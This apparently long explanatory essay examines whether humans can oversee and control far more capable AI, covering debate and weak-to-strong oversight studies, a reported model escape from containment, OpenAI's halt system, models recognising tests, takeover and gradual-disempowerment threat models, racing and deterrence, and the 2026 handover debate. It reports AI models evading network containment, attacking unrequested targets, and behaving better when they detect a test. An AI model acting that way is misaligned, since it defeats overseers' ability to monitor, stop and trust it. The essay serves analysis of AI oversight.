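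Parasites are a better exception. A horsehair worm grows inside a cricket and then makes the cricket jump into water, where the worm breeds and the cricket often drowns. The worm understands nothing about crickets. Natural selection gave it a reliable way to produce this one behaviour, through trial and error over a vast number of generations. People can also influence an AI system without understanding it, such as by retraining it or cutting off its power, but they won't get millions of attempts to do so with a superintelligence.

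In most cases where a weaker party has supervised a stronger one, both were people of roughly similar intelligence who differed only in knowledge. These cases are therefore better evidence about overseers who lack expertise than about overseers who could never acquire it.

### Shareholders, governments and patients

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may want something different. ("Agent" here means someone who acts for somebody else.) Suppose the agent can gain G by cheating but will lose L if caught, and the chance of getting caught is p. Cheating pays on average if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so an agent who cares only about these sums will stay honest if

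p > G / (G + L)

A manager who could steal $1 million, but would lose $9 million in future pay if caught, stays honest as long as the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. If the manager has only $1 million to lose, the chance of detection has to be above 50 per cent. A wider capability gap between the supervisor and the supervised makes cheating harder to detect, and a machine may have very little to lose.

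Shareholders rarely understand a large company's accounts, so they rely on auditors, who sometimes fail. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which was hiding huge debts. In 2000, Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. The investor Jim Chanos read the published accounts and bet heavily that Enron's share price would fall. It fell from about $90 to less than $1 in under 18 months. Rival experts are evidently most useful when they gain from finding a fault.

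AI companies have begun to bring in outside auditors. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication are sensible precautions after cases like Enron. But OpenAI set up this pilot itself, whereas listed companies are required by law to have auditors.

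Civilian governments face a greater danger, because an army knows more about war than they do and has the weapons. When President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War in 1951, MacArthur was popular and thought Truman was wrong, but he gave up his command. Governments elsewhere have fared much worse. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them succeeded.

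Governments that keep control of their armies usually pay and supply them reliably, and have officers who believe that soldiers should obey civilians. Any coup also needs the cooperation of many people who could refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. This protection is weaker with a collective of identical AI copies, because whatever leads one copy to go along with a plan will probably lead the others to do the same.

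Patients can seldom judge a doctor's reasoning, but licensing boards, second opinions and malpractice law help protect them, and most doctors want them to get better. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, instead murdered an estimated 250 patients over more than 20 years. David Spiegelhalter and colleagues later showed that routine monitoring of death rates could have raised the alarm more than a decade before his arrest in 1998. The monitors would only have needed to count deaths and compare them with other doctors' figures, which requires no medical knowledge. This method works when the harm is visible and happens many times, so it would not help against an AI that needed to act against its owners only once.

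| What helps the overseer | Would it work with AI? |
|---|---|
| Rival experts | Yes, but as AI improves they would have to be other AI systems, which may share the same faults |
| Law | It can punish owners and developers, but a machine has no liberty or savings to lose |
| Reputation | Developers can withdraw a model with a bad record, but a good record may not carry over to the next version |
| Dependence on the principal | Yes, while people own the computers and power stations |
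| Conscience | Only if training has produced something similar |

Overseers can deter an AI agent only if they can take away something that matters to its goals. Threatening to retrain or shut down a reckless agent whose only goal is its current task would achieve little. An agent with long-term goals would have more to lose, but also more reason to plan against its overseers.

### Corporations

Corporations are the hardest case for the argument, because people already live with organisations that can do far more than any individual. Grace takes the usual case for AI risk and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people want, and money and influence help with almost any goal. By the same reasoning, corporations would take control of the future from humans and make it worthless. They do cause serious problems, but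 people don't generally expect them to end civilisation. Grace accepts that there may be a relevant difference, such as that corporations consist of humans or are not clever or coherent enough, but says the case for AI risk would then need to include it.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied that humans can't combine into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, those corporations would need to be given the right values. Chess provides some support for the first claim. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players, and he won in 62 moves. The crowd surely played better than its average member, but adding another 50,000 people would not have made it superhuman. Corporations do much better at designing rockets, because engineers can divide that work into parts.

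Soares's reply depends on premise 2, that machines combine better than people do. So far, the evidence for this premise comes mainly from work that a computer can check, such as the Fermat and Axiom projects.

Another difference Ngo points to is that firms are staffed by humans. Employees need the same air and food as everyone else, and a chief executive who wanted to poison a city would have trouble finding staff to do it. This protection weakens as firms replace staff with AI agents, even if the owners stay the same.

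Governments have sometimes struggled to control corporations, even though the staff were human. The English East India Company conquered much of India and by the early nineteenth century had an army of about 200,000. Parliament passed its first major law to regulate the Company in 1773, but took over the government of India only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the Company. The state eventually gained control, partly because the Company still needed its charter and the Royal Navy, and because the Company's abilities did not double every few months, as those of AI agents might.

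Grace's objection refutes any version of the argument that predicts a loss of control from great ability and imperfect goals alone. It doesn't refute premise 5, but the corporate record supports that premise only weakly. To apply the premise to AI, one has to expect either a capability gap much larger than the one between a government and a company, or companies with hardly any people left in them.

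### Checking an answer and finding one

Overseers can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves. For example, anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, which takes a moment. Finding a factor by trying each prime in turn takes 24 attempts. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has publicly factored the product of two well-chosen primes of that size.

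Computer-checked proofs have the same advantage. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one in Lean doesn't require understanding why it works, because a small program called the kernel can check each step. The capability gap therefore hardly matters for this kind of work, and mathematicians can trust the Claude agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading all of it. They do have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would not help.

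On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. A referee who spent a week on each of the roughly 400 others would need more than seven years.

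OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. A proof checker would reject a sign error that a tired referee might miss. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but readers had had only a day to look for errors. The episode shows how supervision can fail without deception, because a machine can produce plausible work faster than people can read it. Proof code solves this problem for mathematics, and OpenAI's model could write it for nearly half of its output.

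Checking can also be harder than producing. A programmer who wants to hide a flaw in a large program needs to add only one, but an inspector must rule out every possible flaw to certify it. Drugs are an intermediate case because a trial can show whether one works but may take years.

Strategy and policy advice have no comparable check. If an AI system advises a government to join an alliance, it may be 20 years before anyone can judge the result, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. Checking the system's record on smaller questions with quick answers would help the government identify an incompetent adviser, but not one that gave honest advice on small matters and dishonest advice on a large one. People also disagree about what a good result would be, so even perfect foresight would not settle whether the advice was sound.

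### Weak judges and strong debaters

Researchers have tried to measure how well a weak judge can assess a stronger system when there is no such check. Much of this work uses debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

Early experiments with language models suggest that debate helps weaker judges more reliably when they lack information than when they lack skill. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on stories they had not read, while the debaters had the text and could quote from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time and weaker AI judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without help. These judges mainly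 lacked information, which quotations can supply. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem but was worse than the debaters at solving it. Debate then had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, treats supervision across a capability gap as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to deceive it. Each model gets separate Elo ratings for the two roles. The researchers tested models in four such games and fitted curves relating these ratings to general ability. They used the curves to estimate how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 Elo points more capable than the overseer. The estimates allow for intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one.

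| Game | Estimated success of supervision at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding secret killers | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated war game | 9.4% |

Success became rarer still with stronger systems. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 0.09 per game, and in three of the four games supervisors did little better than that. These success rates are projections from fitted curves, and the system in each game was trying to deceive its overseer, which real systems may not do. The results are still the most direct support for premise 5. They also show that success depends heavily on the type of task, since supervision succeeded about five times as often in debate as in looking for malicious code.

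Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Those who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were about 10 per cent more accurate than those who consulted one. The improvement was 15.2 per cent for people who started with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 per cent for sceptics. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

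In *Confirmation Bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to everyday use. They told people that an AI system was usually, but not always, right and asked them to check its answers. None of the methods the researchers tried improved the checking overall, though showing people arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong. In a second study, people who did their own research online became more confident in the system's answers, even when those answers were wrong. An overseer used to a reliable system may find its rare errors especially hard to notice.

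Overseers also influence a system by training it on their judgements. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested whether a strong model would just learn its weaker teacher's mistakes. It measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(strong model with weak teacher − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct answers − weak teacher)

If a weak model scores 60 per cent on a task and a strong model trained on correct answers scores 90, the gap between them is 30 points. A strong model that scores 84 after learning from the weak one has recovered 24 of those points, or 80 per cent of the gap. GPT-4 recovered nearly that much on a range of language tasks when a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 taught it with the best method. Strong models usually recovered only about 10 per cent when the task was to predict which chatbot answers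 people would prefer. A weak overseer can therefore sometimes bring out abilities it lacks, but less reliably where success depends on human preferences.

Training on approval can make supervision worse. Field reports Hinton's warning that a system which produces answers people like is not necessarily pursuing the goals those people intended. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on people's approval and found that the models became more convincing without becoming better at the tasks. After this training, people who had only a few minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

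### OpenAI's halt system

Overseers who can't judge a system's work may still be able to stop it, as long as, like the slow chief executive, they learn of the problem in time.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before a person stopped it manually.

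OpenAI already had a rule for this situation. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company would immediately halt any process if staff could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The September run lasted about five times that long. The oversight failed even though the overseers understood well enough what had gone wrong and the model did not resist.

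OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But this pause lasted only 11 days, and a company would lose far more by pausing for several years.

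OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself goes down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives a fuller account. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

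The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the model. In September the slow part came after the alert, so a faster switch would have helped, but it would not help if nobody noticed a problem. OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. That is a clear event that software can detect, but there is no equally clear sign that a model has given subtly bad advice.

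Another reason to automate monitoring is the number of actions AI agents take. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematical problem, and that people don't review each of the many actions taken during training. Automated monitoring also takes resources, about 20 per cent extra computing according to eWeek, so a company under pressure could cut it.

According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI relies mainly on containment while a model is in research. Once staff start to use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. The halt system therefore has the strongest confinement behind it when the model is least useful. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of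 continuing any advanced training run. It describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration because new abilities make them hard to produce with the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power.

### Machines that recognise a test

Safety reviews depend on tests, and a test is informative only if the system behaves in it as it would elsewhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in a November 2026 review, found that the model more often showed signs of knowing it was in a test. OpenAI also reported that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. It may have taken fewer because it had improved, or because it was better at noticing when OpenAI was watching.

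Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Its overseers will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests. If the next version recognises 96 per cent of tests, that figure will fall to 0.2 per cent, even though the model misbehaves just as often in ordinary tasks.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. GPT-6 Astra often attacked uninvolved parties in AISI's exercises, although it usually recognised that the results were fabricated. A model might reason that nothing in a simulation can hurt anybody, so bad behaviour in a test may also be misleading. More capable systems are better at telling tests from real work, so overseers learn less from the same test. This problem affects even tests whose results anyone could read, which makes it separate from the difficulty of understanding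 a machine's reasoning.

Car regulators had the same problem with much simpler software. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators knew how to measure exhaust, but they were measuring it in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, about five years after the first of them went on the road. Developers can similarly monitor AI systems during real work, as OpenAI does, but by then the systems can already do real harm.

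## Takeover, gradual loss and deliberate handover

Control could pass from people to machines in three ways. Machines could seize it, people could lose it gradually as the world comes to depend less on their work, or people could deliberately give it away. Only a seizure involves a contest for power, and the other two could happen even if machines never disobeyed anyone.

### What people could lose

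*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates three kinds of loss. The first is domination, or illegitimate power over others. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they agreed to that power and it helps them play better. An AI system that ran a country's electricity grid and threatened blackouts to get a law passed would dominate that country. Some philosophers think that being able to make the threat would be enough.

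Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life. If AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford food or heating, they would incapacitate those people without intending to harm anyone.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. Disenfranchised people might still live comfortably while AI systems decided which wars to fight and which planets to settle. A world ruled by a human dictator would not count as disenfranchisement, however terrible the government, because a person would still be making the decisions.

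People could suffer some of these losses without the others. Elon Musk has said that after superintelligence people will be "like pet Labradors" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Such people might be well fed, but they would have no say in anything important.

Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. To take over suddenly, AI systems would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage. People would at least know it was happening, and some would resist.

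### Losing control without a contest

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower way humans could lose control. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy. They also need people to do the work, which gives even those without a vote some influence. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that influence disappears, even if no AI seeks power.

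Most governments, for example, depend on taxes from people's wages and spending, so they benefit when people are healthy, educated and employed. Suppose wages provide 80 of every 100 units of tax, and a general strike stops half of all human work. The government loses 40 units and has to negotiate. If AI systems then take over most jobs, wages might provide only 10 units, and the same strike would cost the government 5. Most of its revenue would come from the companies that own the AI systems, so it would listen to them more carefully.

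Governments also need people to carry out their orders. The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow collapsed because soldiers refused to attack. A government with automated police and weapons would not face such refusals. It might still hold elections, but it would risk much less by ignoring the result.

Oil states provide some evidence of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Saudi Arabia doesn't tax its citizens' wages and holds no national elections. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large source of revenue that needs few workers. Norway is only a partial test because it still needs Norwegians to teach its children and staff its army.

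In the economy, AI systems could come to do much of the buying as well as the work, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. In culture, they could write most of the news and choose who sees it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these changes would reinforce each other. A state could protect people whom companies no longer needed as workers or customers, but it would have less reason to try if it no longer needed them either.

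People might also stop understanding what is going on. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Harari thinks finance, politics and science could all become too complicated for anyone to follow.

If people lost control gradually, they would have years to respond while they still had votes and owned the machines, whereas a takeover might be over in days. But each step towards losing control would benefit whoever took it, and no single step would seem dangerous enough to refuse. A company that kept its human staff on principle would lose business to one that replaced its staff with AI. Preventing gradual disempowerment therefore depends more on getting competitors to hold back together than on catching a dangerous machine.

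### Which losses people could reverse

People can take back a decision only if they still have the skill to make it and the power to enforce it.

| What people have lost | What it would take to get it back |
|---|---|
| Day-to-day decisions in a company | New managers, and a few months of worse results |
| A skill that nobody practises any more | Years of training, if good records or a few experts remain |
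| The state's need for workers and soldiers | The agreement of whoever controls the machines |
| Sole legal authority, after granting AI systems rights | A change in the law, and some means of enforcing it |
| Weapons and power stations that a hostile system holds | Victory in a war against it |
| Their lives | Nothing would work |

People can easily underestimate the first two losses because they seem harmless. A hospital that lets an AI system choose treatments can go back to using doctors next year, but perhaps not after 30 years without training any. According to *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, people should keep their own decision-making institutions even after a handover, because the AI systems might hand decisions back. This precaution would take fairly little effort, though an institution that makes no real decisions for decades may not work well when people need it.

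### Would machines leave people alone?

Some critics expect badly aligned machines to trade with people, avoid them or ignore them, because fighting takes a lot of resources. Many animals behave in similar ways. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish that could easily swallow them. Several species of warbler share the same spruce trees by feeding in different parts of them. In 2018, Kaitlyn Gaynor and colleagues reviewed studies of 62 mammal species and found that mammals tend to become more active at night where people disturb them.

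In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace answers the claim that a superintelligence would have no more use for people than people have for ants. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning places people can't reach. Grace thinks people don't trade with them mainly because neither side can explain what it wants. AI systems can already talk to people, so a much wider gap in ability would not necessarily rule out trade.

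A related economic argument, comparative advantage, doesn't guarantee that people can earn a living. The argument is that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some jobs to others and spending the time on what they do best. But if an AI system can do an hour of a person's work for ten cents, nobody has much reason to pay the person more than that. Twelve hours of work would then earn $1.20, and a person who needed $20 a day would starve despite having a comparative advantage.

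Horses went through something similar. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced most of them. Farmers had nothing against horses, but they stopped breeding animals they no longer needed. Unlike horses, people own property and could live on the income from it, but only for as long as the machines respected their ownership.

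Partnerships between species can also weaken when one side finds an alternative. Peas and clover feed bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen. When a farmer adds nitrogen fertiliser, the plants form fewer of the nodules that house the bacteria.

A simple calculation shows what peace depends on. Suppose an agent could gain V by taking everything people own, at a cost of C in fighting, or could gain T by trading with them. If it cares only about its own gain, it will prefer trade when

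T > V − C

If V is 100, C is 70 and T is 40, trade is better for the agent, since taking everything would yield only 30 (V − C). If the agent learns to do most of the work itself and T falls to 10, taking everything, which still yields 30, becomes better. People would then be safe only if they could make a fight more damaging to the agent or if it cared about them. A stronger agent would also have a lower C.

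Humans would have little protection in being ignored by AI agents that wanted the same resources. Machines need land, metals, energy and often water for cooling. Most of the wild mammals that have disappeared since 1850 did so because people wanted the land for something else, not because people set out to fight them.

The coexistence view is therefore convincing for machines that still need people to build power stations and repair data centres. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property and enforce contracts, which would make trade more dependable and give both sides something to lose from a conflict. This might work well while the two sides need each other, but it would also help AI systems acquire what they would need to manage without people.

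### Racing to build superintelligence

Companies and governments that race to build superintelligence generally expect to control it. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that superintelligence would instead absorb its builders' power, so they would not gain the power they are racing for. To get an advantage from it, they would have to let it act, for example by designing weapons or directing cyber defences. They would gain most by letting it work at full speed, without waiting for their approval. The more they used it, the fewer decisions they would make themselves, until they were like a chief executive too slow to keep up with the company.

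Suppose that building superintelligence and keeping control of it is worth 100, and losing control costs 1,000. If p is the chance of keeping control, racing is better than nobody building it only if

100p > 1,000(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 1,000/1,100, or about 91 per cent. At 80 per cent, the expected result is 80 − 200 = −120. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, if the technology is feasible, would just about justify racing on these figures. His higher estimate from 2022 would not.

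People who favour racing reply that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. Suppose the country that came second would lose 300 if its rival built a superintelligence and kept control of it, and that everyone would share the loss if any builder lost control.

| What happens | Chance of keeping control | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | – | 0 |
| Win without cutting corners | 80% | −120 |
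| A careful rival wins | 80% | −440 |
| Win by cutting corners | 50% | −450 |

If the rival is certain to build the AI, winning the race is much better than staying out, though still a bad gamble. But if hurrying reduces the chance of keeping control from 80 per cent to below about 51 per cent, letting the careful rival win would be better. An enforceable agreement that nobody will build the AI would be better than either. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the case for racing depends on how determined the rival is and how much racing reduces safety.

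In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules, and says that democracies already have a large lead in computing power.

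The essayist Scott Alexander has defended a version of this for careful companies, which would build dangerous AI as far ahead of their competitors as possible and then use the lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this closely resembles a nationalist plan to dominate the world with AI, since both assume that "we" are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. Every competitor could reason this way, and if they all did, the careful company would have less time to make its AI safe before the others caught up.

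Companies have options between racing and giving up for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if nobody follows. This limits what the company can lose compared with an open-ended pause. Irving admits that conditional plans are difficult because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

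### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that voluntary pauses by companies can stop the race to build superintelligence, and look to governments instead. They argue that any country's attempt to build it threatens every other country, because that country could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and might then be able to dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres.

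The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. To keep it stable, governments would state in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. The other two parts of the strategy are nonproliferation and competitiveness. To prevent proliferation, governments would track advanced chips and protect model weights from theft, keeping both away from terrorists. To stay competitive, they would make more chips at home, to depend less on Taiwan, and adopt AI in their economies and armed forces.

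The strategy addresses the racers' main worry, that a rival will finish first, by preventing anyone from finishing. Deterrence is easier with nuclear weapons, however, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A training run looks much like any other use of a data centre, and rivals could disagree about which one was a bid for dominance. They would also have little time to respond. At METR's recent doubling rate, a project's AI could handle tasks about three times as long after six months in hiding. Hendrycks and his co-authors list escalation thresholds among the problems that technology alone can't solve. A mistaken attack on a data centre could start the kind of war the strategy is supposed to prevent.

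Deterrence also does little to prevent gradual loss of control, because no rival would bomb a country for letting AI run its ministries. The competitiveness part of the strategy might speed up the loss, since it calls for carefully integrating AI into military command. The paper lists keeping human control over such systems as a problem, but competition would press each country to relax that control.

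### Trusting machines and letting them decide

Handover here means a deliberate human decision to give AI lasting authority over major decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems could ruin them if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when the systems in practice make the choices, even if people still approve them. Similarly, a child king may sign every law while his chief minister makes the decisions, so predicting whether the kingdom will go to war requires studying the minister.

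Kokotajlo expects powerful people to hand over trust too early, for example by letting AI systems that may be misaligned do AI research. He also expects them to hand over decisions too late, by insisting on human approval long after it has stopped being useful. People could then face the risks of powerful AI without getting many of its benefits. A reader objected that trust is hard to define, since employees could wreck their company if they all agreed to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed them control. The reader preferred to ask how good the checks are, which seems a more useful question for people who have to design them.

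*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the fullest case for handover. It argues that AI systems could be wiser, kinder and quicker than human leaders, and that powerful future technology will require decisions too fast and too difficult for people. It also argues that keeping people in charge is dangerous too, because human societies have made terrible moral mistakes, usually without noticing, and might mistreat digital minds on an enormous scale if most future minds are digital.

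The proposal would require AI systems to show, before a handover, that they were aligned, coherent, highly intelligent and good at philosophy. They would also have to be willing to change their values for good reasons and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. People might keep the solar system and leave decisions about the rest of the universe to AI. Bentham's Bulldog compares handover to electing representatives, who also make decisions on other people's behalf.

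However, people might not be able to remove a superintelligence the way voters can remove their representatives at the next election. They would also depend on its goodwill to honour the deal about the solar system. The conditions are sensible, but people would have to check that they were met, and a system that can tell when it is being tested could pass without being trustworthy. The case for handover is much stronger if people can reverse it, because otherwise they would have to be right about the machine the first time. Forethought, a research organisation, raised the question of reversibility in a podcast with the essay's author.

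### The dispute of late 2026

The public argument began in September, when Amodei (2026) proposed slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. By his account, the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

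Under the plan, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

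In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. Independent evaluators partly address his objection, though a company that admits them voluntarily can also stop admitting them.

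In November the argument turned to what the companies were slowing down for. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo found such views common in San Francisco and asked what democracy would mean under such an AI and when most people would have agreed to its rule. The essay also quotes Scott Alexander's suggestion that people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned could tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

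In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the figure is a rough impression. It also doesn't separate people who want a handover from those who are resigned to one, like the man in the essay.

On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies could ever safely release some of their increasingly capable internal models. According to Castro, the report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal would not make it safe. Kokotajlo's distinction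 supports this, because a company that uses such a model to build the next one already trusts it with a great deal.

The next day, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compared this with driverless cars, which they said people should use once statistics show that they are safer. The comparison works for decisions that are frequent and easy to check. Driverless cars make millions of trips, anyone can count the crashes, and a city can still ban them. A government that handed over its foreign policy would have no such record to check and no such way to reverse its decision.

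Mills also collected earlier remarks in which Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

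Amodei responded on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In the post, which Castro describes, he argued that greater efficiency or security would never justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. That distinction covers most of the remarks Mills quoted, but an AI that distributed an economy's resources would be much closer to governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

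Some of Anthropic's main competitors opposed handover. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that people should not accept one. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control for commercial advantage while building the same kinds of product. His complaint seems fair, because a company's slogans do not determine how many decisions its customers delegate.

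Others rejected handover even if it would go well. Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reacted against a future in which loving, paternalistic machines do everything essential. Better evidence that the machines were safe would not answer this objection, because people who value governing themselves may reasonably want to make their own decisions even when the machines would make better ones.

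Williams did not believe Amodei's denial, and thought that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders pointed to support for handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thought the industry had a deeper problem. In his view, most AI leaders know that people don't want a handover, but have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence. He discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to use well-aligned AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. This would need a limit on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce.

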